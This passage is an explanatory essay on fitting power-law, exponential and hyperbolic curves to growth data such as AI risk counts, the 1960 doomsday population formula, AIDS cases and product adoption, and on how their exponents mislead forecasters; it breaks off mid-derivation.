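# Power-law curves fitted to AI risk against calendar year, and how their exponents mislead

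## Three growth curves: power law, exponential and hyperbola

A power law in time is a curve on which a quantity grows as a fixed power of the time since some starting date. Researchers have fitted such curves to epidemics and to the spread of new words. Anyone can also fit one to a risk quantity, a number that people track over time because they take it to indicate danger from artificial intelligence (AI), such as the yearly count of incidents in which an AI system did harm. The fit yields an exponent, the power to which time is raised, and someone might caption a chart with an exponent of 3 "risk grows as the third power of time".

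A reader of that caption will mostly want to know what to expect next year, but cannot work this out from the caption alone. "Time" here means time since an anchor year, the year from which the power law starts counting, and the fitted exponent depends on which year is chosen. If the anchor year is 2015, the risk quantity in 2027 will be (12/11)³ times its value in 2026, a rise of 30%. It will rise by 27% the year after, and by a smaller percentage each year after that. Growth "as the third power" therefore slows in percentage terms from the start, even though it sounds explosive. Comparing it with an exponential and a hyperbola makes this clearer.

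### Growth rates and doubling times

The power law has the formula

y = A(t − t0)^α

where y is the risk quantity, t the date, t0 the anchor year, α the exponent and A a constant that sets the scale. The growth rate is the proportional change per year, which is the same thing as the slope of the logarithm of y against time. Since log y = log A + α·log(t − t0), that slope is

growth rate = α/(t − t0).

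The numerator stays fixed while the denominator gains one every year, so the growth rate can only fall. The doubling time T follows from asking when y reaches twice its present value. Setting ((t − t0 + T)/(t − t0))^α equal to 2 and solving for T gives

doubling time = (t − t0)(2^(1/α) − 1),

which lengthens in proportion to the time already elapsed. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015), in *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, use a shorter formula, (t − t0)·ln 2/α. It treats the growth rate of the moment as if it would last through the whole doubling, and so comes out somewhat low.

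With α = 3, t0 = 2015 and A = 1, the numbers run as follows.

| Year | y | Growth rate | Doubling time | Increase over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 125 | 60% a year | 1.3 years | 91 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 30% a year | 2.6 years | 331 |
| 2035 | 8,000 | 15% a year | 5.2 years | 1,261 |

The growth rates are instantaneous. With compounding over the year, the actual rise from 2020 to 2021 is 73%. Between 2020 and 2035 the yearly increment grows almost fourteenfold, while the growth rate falls to a quarter of its 2020 value. With any exponent above 1, the increments grow while the growth rate falls, so it can be true of the same curve that incidents are accumulating faster each year and that their percentage growth is slowing. An exponent of 1 gives equal yearly increments, and an exponent below 1 gives shrinking ones.

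The exponential, y = A·e^(kt), has a constant growth rate k and a constant doubling time ln 2/k. It needs no anchor year, because moving the start of the calendar only changes A. Komarova, Schang and Wodarz (2020) fitted both curves to national case counts in *Patterns of the COVID-19 pandemic spread around the world*. Shifting day zero changed the power law's exponent but not the exponential's rate.

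The hyperbola counts time backwards from a date in the future:

y = A/(tc − t)^q

Here tc is the blow-up date, at which the formula becomes infinite, and q is again an exponent. The growth rate is q/(tc − t), which rises as the remaining time runs out. For the doubling time, the remaining time has to shrink by a factor of 2^(1/q), so

doubling time = (tc − t)(1 − 2^(−1/q)).

When q = 1, each doubling takes half the time remaining before the blow-up date, tc. Ten years before tc, the next doubling takes five years and the one after it takes two and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit in before tc.

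To make the three curves easier to compare, the next table gives each a value of 100 and a growth rate of 30% a year in 2025.

| Curve | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 3, t0 = 2015 | 12.5 | 100 | 133 | 220 | 338 | 686 |
| Exponential, k = 0.3 | 22 | 100 | 135 | 246 | 448 | 1,488 |
| Hyperbola, q = 3, tc = 2035 | 30 | 100 | 137 | 292 | 800 | 100,000 |

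The three curves' values for 2026 differ by at most about 3%, less than the noise in most yearly counts. By 2034 the hyperbola is almost 150 times as high as the power law. Both have an exponent of 3, so a reader can't interpret an exponent without knowing which curve it came from. The terminology adds to the confusion, because physicists often call the hyperbola a "finite-time-singular power law". In *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, Hüsler and Sornette (2011) warn against confusing it with an ordinary power of t, which exists for all later times, whereas the hyperbola stops at tc.

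Hardly anyone who fits a hyperbola expects the quantity to become infinite. Hüsler and Sornette read the blow-up date, tc, as a sign that the system must enter a different regime around then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their own successors, similarly argues that a hyperbola may describe a long stretch of growth better than an exponential does and still fail before tc. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it means that its users have the least confidence in the most striking number in the fit, the date.

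### One equation for all three

The three curves are solutions of a single equation,

dy/dt = k·y^m

where dy/dt is the speed at which y grows, k is a positive constant, and m sets how strongly that speed depends on the size already reached. Doubling y multiplies the speed by 2^m. If m is 0, size makes no difference and y climbs by the same amount each year. If m is 1, twice the size means twice the speed.

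To solve the equation for any m other than 1, divide both sides by y^m and integrate:

y^(1 − m) = (1 − m)·k·t + constant

Take m below 1. The right-hand side then rises steadily from zero at some date t0, and taking the root makes y proportional to (t − t0)^(1/(1 − m)). This is a power law with

α = 1/(1 − m).

At m = 1 the integral is a logarithm and the solution is an exponential. For m above 1 the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at a date tc. Since y now carries a negative power, y goes to infinity there, and the result is a hyperbola with

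q = 1/(m − 1).

If the process has value y0 at time zero, the solution in *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) blows up at tc = 1/((m − 1)·k·y0^(m − 1)), so a larger y0 or k brings the blow-up date closer.

In the cubic example, m = 2/3, so doubling the risk quantity multiplies its speed of growth by 2^(2/3), an increase of 59%. Because speed increases by a smaller proportion than size, the growth rate, which is speed divided by size, falls.

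Writers use different letters for m. Ord calls it r. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, call it p. Watanabe (2025), in *Sub-exponential Growth Dynamics in Complex Systems*, calls it α, which here denotes the exponent on time. Watanabe fitted the equation to the spread of new words and names in about a billion Japanese blog articles. Among the words that a single curve could describe, the most common value of m was near 0.5. This corresponds to α = 2 in our notation, meaning that use of the word grew roughly as the square of time. "Shale gas" had an m of 1.03, which is practically exponential. Someone who mistook Watanabe's 0.5 for an exponent on time would conclude that use of the typical new word rises by smaller and smaller amounts, when the amounts actually get larger.

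In Ord's table of solutions, the quantity grows as t² when m = 1/2 and as t^1000 when m = 0.999. Above m = 1 the solutions are hyperbolas, with q = 1000 at m = 1.001, q = 1 at m = 2, and q = 1/2 at m = 3. A larger α therefore means stronger feedback from size to speed, while a larger q means weaker feedback. A very large value of either exponent indicates that the curve is close to an exponential.

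The approach to the exponential is easy to follow for the hyperbola. Hold today's growth rate fixed at g and push the blow-up date further off. Since g = q/(tc − t), the exponent q has to grow along with the remaining time. After s more years the quantity has multiplied by

(1 − g·s/q)^(−q)

and as q increases this tends to e^(g·s), the exponential. Take g = 30% a year and look three years ahead. With q = 1 the blow-up date is 3.3 years away and the quantity multiplies by 10. With q = 3 and a blow-up date ten years away it multiplies by 2.9, and with q = 30 and a century to go, by 2.49. The exponential gives 2.46. No series of ordinary quality would separate the last two.

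Something like this happened to Hüsler and Sornette. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbola, each with an added constant, to atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1959 to 2009. The hyperbola had its blow-up date in 2132, more than a century beyond the data, and the two curves fitted about equally well. Over the longer span from 1850 to 2009 they declared the hyperbola the clear winner, with squared errors 12% lower. That is a modest gain for a curve with one more free parameter, on a series that joins ice-core measurements to air samples, and they concede that the joining is not fully warranted. (Their own exponent, δ, is 1/q, so where they write of a small exponent that looks exponential, they mean a large q.)

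Treating a power law as an exponential can produce large forecast errors even when the two are close. Chowell and Viboud simulated outbreaks that start from one case, with k = 0.4 per day and m = 0.96, which gives a power law with α = 25 and an anchor date 62.5 days before the first case. The growth rate falls from 40% a day at the start to 27% by day 30. Without random variation, the power law reaches about 18,000 cases by day 30, while an exponential that kept the opening rate would reach about 163,000. In a fairer comparison, Chowell and Viboud fitted an exponential to the first 15 days of each simulated outbreak, but its forecasts for the next 15 days still diverged quickly from the simulated counts.

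Growth can also follow curves other than these three. Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises. Every hyperbola is superexponential, but not every superexponential curve is a hyperbola. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date. A rising growth rate is therefore evidence of a blow-up date only if one has already assumed that the curve has the form dy/dt = k·y^m.

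The form of the curve also depends on what is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating scale. Elo is the logarithm of an underlying strength that determines the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. With a power law, the choice of measure can change the exponent. The square of a quantity that grows with exponent 3 grows with exponent 6. A running total has an exponent one higher than the yearly count behind it, if both start from zero at the anchor year. Two charts of the same incidents can therefore have different exponents, such as 3 for the yearly count and 4 for the running total.

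### What the curves look like on log plots

A log plot has the date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the quantity on the vertical axis, so equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes. The slope is the growth rate. A log-log plot also takes the logarithm of time, so time must be measured from a particular date.

| Plot | Power law | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
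| log y against the date | bends down | straight, slope k | bends up |
| log y against log(t − t0) | straight, slope α | bends up | bends up |
| log y against log(tc − t), time running leftward | flattens towards tc | flattens towards tc | straight, slope −q |

The ordinary log plot is the best place to begin because it is the only one of the three that can be drawn without first choosing a t0 or a tc. On the other two, the analyst must choose a date before checking whether the data form a straight line.

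Chowell and colleagues plotted running totals of cases in the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic on a log scale, district by district. The lines bent clearly downward over three or more generations of the disease, about six weeks. A straight line or a quadratic in time fitted most districts better than an exponential. Plotting the square root of the counts is a way to check for quadratic growth, which then appears as a straight line. Yet the national totals had periods of nearly exponential growth, partly because the virus kept reaching new districts, about one every 13 days in Guinea. Any count that sums over many places or sources can likewise have a different shape from every one of its parts.

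They suggest that the growth is quadratic because people mostly infect those who live near them. The disease then spreads outward as a front, and the area behind it grows as the square of time. Growing caution and control measures could bend the line in the same way, although in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic began, it bent before any intervention had started. Komarova and colleagues classed about 70% of countries' COVID-19 epidemics as following a power law or something close to it. They point out that the growth rate falls anyway on a power law, so a falling rate does not show that a countermeasure is working. A drop in the exponent or a departure from the power law would be better evidence. Likewise, if the doubling time of an AI risk quantity lengthens after a new safety rule, the rule may have had nothing to do with it.

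One more plot avoids the choice of a starting date. Taking logarithms of dy/dt = k·y^m gives

log(dy/dt) = log k + m·log y,

so the logarithm of the speed against the logarithm of the size is a straight line with slope m. For a running total the speed is simply the number of new events in each period. *Alternative graphical displays for the monitoring of epidemic outbreaks* proposes this plot for daily deaths and cases: a slope of 1 means exponential growth, and any other slope means something else. A running total that grew as the third power of time would show a slope of 2/3. The price is noise. Differences between one period and the next scatter far more than the totals do, and with ten yearly points the slope may be hard to tell from 1.

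### Power laws that do not involve dates

Two other kinds of power law come up in discussions of risk, and neither describes growth over the years. One describes the sizes of events. For wars, earthquakes and terrorist attacks, the frequency of events of size x falls roughly as x^(−α) over some range of sizes. If α is 2, the density of events at ten times a given size is a hundred times lower. A higher exponent means fewer extreme events relative to small ones, so it is, if anything, reassuring. The formula does not include the dates of events, so a country could have the same size distribution of attacks in every decade while the yearly number of attacks rises, falls or stays the same.

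Scaling laws in machine learning relate a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it, typically computing power, amount of data or number of parameters. The error falls as a small power of each. Using such a law to forecast a given year requires an assumption about how fast the resource grows. If computing power C grows exponentially, as e^(ct), then a quantity proportional to C^b grows as e^(bct), which is also exponential in time, with a constant doubling time. A power law in compute therefore doesn't support a power law in calendar years.

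## The 1960 population equation that pointed to November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Its authors, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They had fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of world population, and their formula was

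N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. In the notation used above, q is 0.99 and the blow-up date tc is 2026.87, which falls in the middle of November 2026. The day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

Unlike any curve yet fitted to AI data, the 1960 world population curve can be checked against more than sixty years of later data.

### From cooperation to a hyperbola

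The three began with the ordinary equation for population growth, dN/dt = a·N, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. They called a the individual's "productivity", meaning offspring rather than economic output. Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population grows, because its members compete for food and attract predators. Growth then slows and the population levels off in an S-shaped curve, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles.

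Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people are different because they communicate. A population whose members can form coalitions comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. On this view more people means better living conditions and a higher a. They wrote a = a0·N^(1/k), which gives

dN/dt = a0·N^(1 + 1/k).

This is the general growth equation from above with m = 1 + 1/k, so its solution is a hyperbola with q = k. They introduced a as weakly dependent on N, but fitting the equation to the data gave k almost exactly 1. The dependence is therefore strong, since at k = 1 doubling the population doubles the growth rate.

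Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, though according to a note they left 1958 out of the calculation. They tried to remove estimates that merely repeated one another. A least-squares fit gave a blow-up date of 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, an exponent of 0.990 ± 0.009 and a scale constant of (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%, which is small for a period in which population grew almost thirtyfold and, for most of the time, no census covered more than part of the world.

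Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This gave them a good deal of confidence in their own forecast, which extended only 4% beyond the last observation.

The forecast extended the record by only 4% in years, but that percentage is a poor measure of how far it extrapolated. On the fitted curve, the population doubles roughly every time the years remaining until November 2026 halve. It therefore doubles fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958, where the data end, and infinitely many times between 1958 and November 2026.

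### How seriously they meant it

The date was partly a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, and it falls on a Friday in 2026. The fit had an error of five and a half years either way, too large to identify a specific year, let alone a day. The paper has other jokes. The authors run the formula backwards to populate Tuscany with 15,000 ape-like "Coal Men" twelve million years ago, and to place the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

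The subtitle is conditional, too: population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not really believe that this would happen. He wanted a striking way to argue for birth control. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level by cutting the average family to just above two children, and mentions heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Science News left out the condition in its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

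Part of the paper was serious, though. The authors concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations. They based this on how closely the past counts followed the curve, so they treated the good fit as evidence about the future, whatever they thought of the curve's prediction of an infinite population.

### The record since 1960

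The next table compares the formula with later counts. The actual figures for 1960 and 1970 are World Bank data from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and those from 2000 onwards are United Nations (UN) figures from Worldometer. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until November 2026.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula ÷ actual | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
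|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.68 | 0.89 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 1.12 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 | 1.55 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 3.4 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.23 | 12 | 53% | 0.9% |

The formula did well for forty years, and for most of that time the actual population was higher than it predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday. In 2000 the formula's prediction was 12% too high, not much worse than its typical error on the historical data. By 2020 the prediction was more than three times the actual population. The formula had put the population at today's 8.3 billion in 2004.

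In 2000, the equation's population total still looked about right, but its growth rate was far too high. The formula implied growth of 3.7% a year, while the actual rate was 1.4% and falling. The totals were close mainly because the world's population had risen above the curve in the 1960s and 1970s, and the curve was only then overtaking it. For any hyperbola, the growth rate therefore gives a much earlier warning than the level, which reflects all past growth and takes decades to go badly wrong.

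Even with the blow-up date moved later by the full 5.5 years of its stated error margin, and the other two parameters unchanged, the formula gives almost 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the actual number. The stated margins measure how far the parameters could move if the population really does follow a hyperbola, and don't include the possibility that it stops following one.

A much cruder forecast would have been more accurate for 2020. Holding the formula's 1960 growth rate constant at 1.5% a year gives an exponential that predicts 6.8 billion people for 2020, an error of 14%. The hyperbola missed by 237%, even though it matched two millennia of history to within 7%. The exponential fits that history very badly, since running it backwards gives a population of one person in about the year 490. A curve's fit to past data can therefore be a poor guide to how well it forecasts.

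### Why growth slowed

The world's population growth rate peaked at 2.2% in 1962 and 1963 and has halved since, according to Our World in Data. Under the equation, the rate would keep rising forever, but it began to fall about two years after the paper came out. The growth rate given by the equation would not have reached 2.2% until about 1982.

The main reason is that people had fewer children. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) puts the global fertility rate at over 5 children per woman in the 1960s and 2.3 in the 2024 UN figures. This decline is part of what demographers call the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first, so the population grows quickly, and birth rates fall some decades later. The 1960 equation covered only the first stage. It tied the growth rate to the number of people, assuming that better living conditions would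 always lead to more surviving offspring. When richer and better-educated parents began to choose smaller families, prosperity no longer led to faster population growth, although people went on cooperating and food production kept up. Average family size is now close to the "just above two" that the proposed peoplo-stat was meant to enforce, even though no world control mechanism was built.

Limits on human reproduction would have stopped the curve anyway. For 2025, the formula gives a population of 96 billion growing at 53% a year, or about 51 billion more people annually. That would require more than one baby a year for every girl and woman on Earth. Anyone could have done this calculation in 1960 and seen that the curve had to fail before the date in the title, though not when.

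Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, offers a more general version of the argument. When q is 1, the time that a population needs to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) equals the time left before the blow-up date. He argues that this time cannot shrink far below a human lifespan, because the process is made up of individual people. In 1960 the blow-up date was 67 years away, so if Yakovenko is right, the formula was already near its limit when it was published.

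### A new curve with a peak in 2030

Yakovenko's main purpose was to refit the data, now running from 10,000 BCE to 2023. His method is simple. For a hyperbola with q = 1,

1/N = (tc − t)/A,

so a plot of 1/N against the date is a straight line that falls to zero at tc. Von Foerster's group had used a log-log plot, which needs a blow-up date in advance. On the 1/N plot the reader extends the line and sees where it lands. (The method does require q to be 1, or close to it.) The refit by Johansen and Sornette, with data up to 2000, had produced acceptable curves for blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050.

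Yakovenko finds a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000, pointing to 2030. This is close to 2026, and he counts it as confirmation of the 1960 pattern, but only for the period after 1700. The earlier data follow a slower curve, at first almost exponential and later close to a hyperbola, with a blow-up date of 3130. The 1960 paper gave Elizabeth I a margin of error of 110 years, but a forecaster who fitted Yakovenko's curve to only the data up to 1700 would have missed 2026 by eleven centuries. The agreement between successive generations of forecasters, which seemed to show that the pattern was stable, depended on about two dozen rough estimates and on the choice of curve.

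The 1/N plot also has a weakness, because most of its height goes to the centuries when there were few people. With Yakovenko's parameters, the hyperbola gives a population of about 8.5 billion in 2000, almost 40% above the true figure. On an axis tall enough to include 1700, that gap takes up less than 3% of the height, so a line can appear to fit very well even if it is badly wrong in the years that matter for a forecast.

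After 2000 the points rise visibly above the line. Yakovenko handles this by replacing tc − t with a quantity that never reaches zero:

N = A/√((tc − t)² + τ²)

Far from tc, this curve is almost the same as the old hyperbola. Near tc, the constant τ dominates and the curve rounds off into a peak. The technique comes from quantum physics, where it describes two energy levels that approach each other and turn away without crossing. With τ = 32 years, a slightly more general version of the curve matches the data from 1700 to 2023, peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

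The formula contains a peak whatever the data look like. It is symmetrical about tc, so the old blow-up date becomes the date of the maximum, and the decline afterwards mirrors the rise. The predicted decline is not based on any observation of a shrinking world population. Yakovenko considered one alternative, a curve by the physicist Sergei Kapitza on which the population levels off and never declines. He rejected it because its yearly increase is largest at tc, whereas the actual yearly increase had passed its maximum decades before 2030. That is a fair reason to reject Kapitza's curve, but it leaves open many others that bend later or more gently.

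The first results are not encouraging. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives UN figures of 8.23 billion for mid-2025 and 8.30 billion for mid-2026, so the UN series has already passed the level at which the fitted curve should peak. Yakovenko warns that his fit applies to World Bank data, which run slightly lower. The World Bank figure for 2024 was 8.14 billion, according to Trading Economics, up 77 million in a year, and two more such increases would take it past the peak as well. A 1% error in the level would hardly matter, but the error in the growth rate matters more, as it did in 2000. The formula puts growth at about 0.4% in 2026, falling to zero in 2030, while the UN figure is 0.83%.

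Official projections put the peak much later.

| Projection | Peak year | Peak population |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko's fitted curve | 2030 | 8.23 billion |
| UN low-fertility scenario | 2053 | 8.9 billion |
| UN medium scenario, 2024 edition | 2084 | just under 10.3 billion |

The low scenario in Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) puts the population at 7.0 billion in 2100, while Yakovenko's formula gives about 3.5 billion. He describes his peak as roughly compatible with the UN's low scenarios, referring to the 2022 edition, but a gap of 23 years and a factor of two by the end of the century is large for a rough match.

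His claim that the UN's projections keep moving toward his own is better supported. The 2019 edition had no population peak before 2100, the 2022 edition put it in 2086, and the 2024 edition in 2084. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports an even earlier estimate of 2056 by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. The UN's figures are extrapolations too, and their record on fertility is not good. But they at least start from the number of women of each age now alive and from assumptions about births and deaths that a critic can dispute one at a time, whereas a critic of Yakovenko's curve can dispute only its shape.

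Yakovenko adds that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history and would leave his main findings intact. That may well be true for a historian, but it also means that 2030, the most quotable number in his paper, could be wrong by twenty years without counting against the theory.

### World output with random shocks

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled gross world product (the total output of the world economy) from 10,000 BCE onwards. His equation belongs to the same family as the 1960 one, with growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger, but he added randomness.

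An ordinary least-squares fit treats each departure from the curve as a separate error that has no effect on later growth. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the size of the economy, which changes all later growth, so a plague delays the blow-up and a run of good luck brings it forward. The model therefore gives a range of possible blow-up dates, with a median of 2047, instead of a single date.

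This is a more honest treatment of uncertainty than ± 5.50 years, but it also assumes that the equation is right, which there are good reasons to doubt. Nobody measured world output in antiquity or the Middle Ages, so economists reconstruct it largely by multiplying population estimates by a guess at income per head, which stayed near subsistence for most of history. For much of its length, the output series is therefore roughly the population series multiplied by a constant, so it can't count as independent support for a hyperbola.

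Recent growth is also a problem for the model. The world economy's doubling time stopped getting shorter around the time population growth peaked. Random shocks can produce a few slow decades, but this slowdown has an obvious cause that the model leaves out. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After the demographic transition, extra wealth stopped leading to more people.

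Those who still take the hyperbola seriously reply that AI could restore the feedback loop behind it, if money can buy machines that do research as it once bought food for more inventors. This argument is coherent and may be correct, but it depends on what AI systems will be able to do, and twelve thousand years of data on farming and industrial economies have no bearing on that.

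## Power laws counted from a known start: AIDS cases, new products and bitcoin

The 1960 equation measured time back from a future date that nobody could observe in advance. When a power law instead measures time from a past event with a known date, such as the day a product went on sale, the analyst has one fewer number to choose. A theory of how the thing spreads may also explain why growth should follow a power of time. Studies of AIDS cases, new products and the price of bitcoin all come close to these conditions, but none meets them all.

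### AIDS cases and the cube of time

Standard models of epidemics predict exponential growth in the early phase. Colgate, Stanley and colleagues (1989), in *Risk behavior-based model of the cubic growth of acquired immunodeficiency syndrome*, reported that the running total of US AIDS cases had instead grown as the cube of time. Their longer article of the same year, *AIDS and a risk-based model*, gives the formula:

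A = 174.6(t − 1981.2)³ + 340

Here A is the total number of cases reported to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, and t is the date in years. The formula stays within 2% of the data from mid-1982 to early 1987, while the total rises from about 700 to 39,000. The constant 340 is nearly half of the total at the start of that period and less than 1% at the end.

The start date of 1981.2 was estimated by fitting the curve, along with the other two constants, rather than taken from the CDC's first description of the disease in June 1981. The best support for the date comes from splitting up the data. Cases among men and women, and among white, black and Hispanic Americans, each followed their own cubic curve, and the curves started within six months of one another. Curves with widely scattered starts would not have added up to a total that fit a cubic so closely.

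Colgate and colleagues explained the cube by how much people differ in risk. Let r be a person's level of risky behaviour, such as the number of new sexual partners a year. They assumed that the number of people at level r falls as r^(−3) above the average, and that people mix mainly with others at a similar level. Within each level, the infection grows exponentially at a rate proportional to r. The people at the highest risk are few and nearly all become infected quickly, then the infection fills the next level down, and so on. A level fills up after a time proportional to 1/r, so by time t the wave has come down to a level r* proportional to 1/t. Nearly everyone above r* is infected, and adding them up gives

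infected ∝ ∫ r^(−3) dr (from r* upwards) ∝ 1/r*² ∝ t².

In a group of San Francisco men infected with HIV, almost nobody developed AIDS in the first two years, and after that about 6% of the original group developed it each year. The number of new AIDS cases each year is therefore proportional to the number of people who had been infected two years earlier. That number grows as t², so the running total of AIDS cases grows as t³.

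The constants can be checked against each other. The formula implies 524·t² new cases a year, where t is now the number of years since 1981.2. Dividing by 0.06 gives 8,730·t² people infected two years before, or about 700,000 for early 1988. After allowing for unreported cases and cases outside the official definition, Colgate and colleagues estimated about one million, the bottom of the CDC's range of 1 to 1.5 million.

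The weak point is the assumption that the number of people falls as r^(−3). If it fell as r^(−4), the same argument would give cases growing as t⁴. The evidence for the power of 3 came from men at London clinics and from Alfred Kinsey's survey of American men, published in 1948, and Colgate and colleagues admitted that the partner data were too crude or the samples too small to settle it. They also developed the model to explain a cube they had already found, so it fits an exponent of 3 but did not predict it. The model also implies, as they could check, that the people infected earliest should be those at the highest risk. This agreed with what the CDC had found, whereas a model in which everyone mixes at random puts most early infections among people of average risk.

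When cases grow as the cube of time, their doubling time keeps lengthening, but newspapers had credited the slowdown to safer sex. Colgate and colleagues calculated that people who developed AIDS in early 1988 had caught the virus, on average, in late 1983, when safer habits were only starting to spread. Earlier patients had caught it before that, so changes in behaviour came too late to explain the slowdown up to 1987.

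### How the cube did after 1987

A forecaster in 1984 could easily have chosen an exponential instead. In *Modeling the incidence of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, Wiley, Echenberg and colleagues (1986) reported that the running totals of cases in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles had doubled in the 10 to 11 months before July 1984, but warned that this rate would not necessarily last. The next table starts from the cubic curve's value for July 1984 and shows the national totals if cases across the country had doubled at that rate from then on.

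| Date | Cube | Doubling every 10.5 months | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1984 | 6,600 | 6,600 | |
| Early 1987 | 39,000 | 58,000 | about 39,000 |
| Third quarter of 1988 | 72,000 | 174,000 | 74,904 |
| October 1995 | 547,000 | 52 million | 501,000 |
| End of 2000 | 1.36 million | 3.1 billion | 774,000 |

In July 1984 the cubic and exponential curves were hard to tell apart, because the cubic's next doubling, like the exponential's, took between 10 and 11 months. Within three years the exponential was 50% too high, and it implied that a fifth of the US population would have AIDS by 1995.

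The cube's success in 1988 and 1995 is less impressive than it looks, because the CDC had widened its definition of AIDS in 1987. About 14% of the 74,904 cases fell under the new categories. Without them the total is about 64,000, roughly 10% below the cube. Some of that gap may be cases not yet reported to the CDC, since the typical reporting delay had grown from three months to about two years. Colgate and colleagues expected growth among gay men to drop below the cube as safer habits took effect.

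In 1993 the CDC widened the definition again, to include people with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, per microlitre of blood. Reports roughly doubled that year and then declined. From 1996, combinations of antiretroviral drugs kept many infected people from developing AIDS. By 2000 the CDC was receiving about 40,000 reports a year, while the cubic curve would have added 195,000. The close match in 1995 was also partly due to the new definition. At the end of 1992 the total was about 253,000, about 12% below the curve, and it came back to within 10% only after the CDC began to count people whom the original data would have left out.

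### New products counted from launch day

With consumer products, the start date really is fixed before the fit. Jin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, counted time from the launch of each product and divided its total by the total on the first day, month or year. In their formula,

I(t)/I(1) = t^η,

the exponent η is the only free number. The phone data covered 3.6 million customers of a northern European network between 2006 and 2014. Jin and colleagues also analysed North American car sales, downloads of iPhone apps, and the number of scientists publishing in fields that began in the 1980s.

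They compared the power law with an exponential and a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out exponential. They chose between the three using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters.

| | Number studied | Early period | Power law preferred | Power law fits closely (R² of at least 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone handsets | 885 | 180 days | 98.6% | 27% |
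| Cars | 126 | 4 months | 83.5% | 29% |
| iPhone apps | 2,672 | 7 days | 79.6% | 38% |
| Scientific fields | 6,399 | 18 years | 74.1% | 27% |

The last two columns measure different things. A power law usually fit better than the alternatives, but it fit only about three in ten products closely. The early periods are also short. Four months of monthly car sales give only four data points, which almost any rising curve can fit. When Jin and colleagues instead ended each product's early period at the point where its own growth peaked, the power law still fit best in 73% to 90% of cases.

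They also tested the method on data that should be exponential. It classified 89% of 168 influenza outbreaks in US states as exponential, along with all 100 artificial exponential curves. This makes the result for products much more convincing, because the method does not classify all growth as a power law. Few studies that fit a single series include such a control.

The exponents differ from product to product, so forecasters have no general exponent to apply to a new product. Jin and colleagues examined groups with exponents near 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0, and only 4% to 9% of products were better described by straight-line growth, an exponent of 1.

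Their explanation rests on the phone records, which show who switched from which handset to which. People switched more often to handsets that already had many users, and less often to older ones. New models came out at a steady pace, so the number of newer rivals grew in proportion to a handset's age t. The rate of switching to it fell as 1/t. If N is the number of users, these effects give

dN/dt = η·N/t

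in the early phase. The growth rate is η/t, the signature of a power law whose anchor is the launch date, and the solution is N = h·t^η, with h a constant. The result needs the decline with age to be close to 1/t, and when Jin and colleagues tried other powers of t, the data agreed best with a power of 1. With a clearly different power, growth would not follow a power law in time.

Users also leave, and the full solution is

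N = h·t^η·e^(−t/τ)

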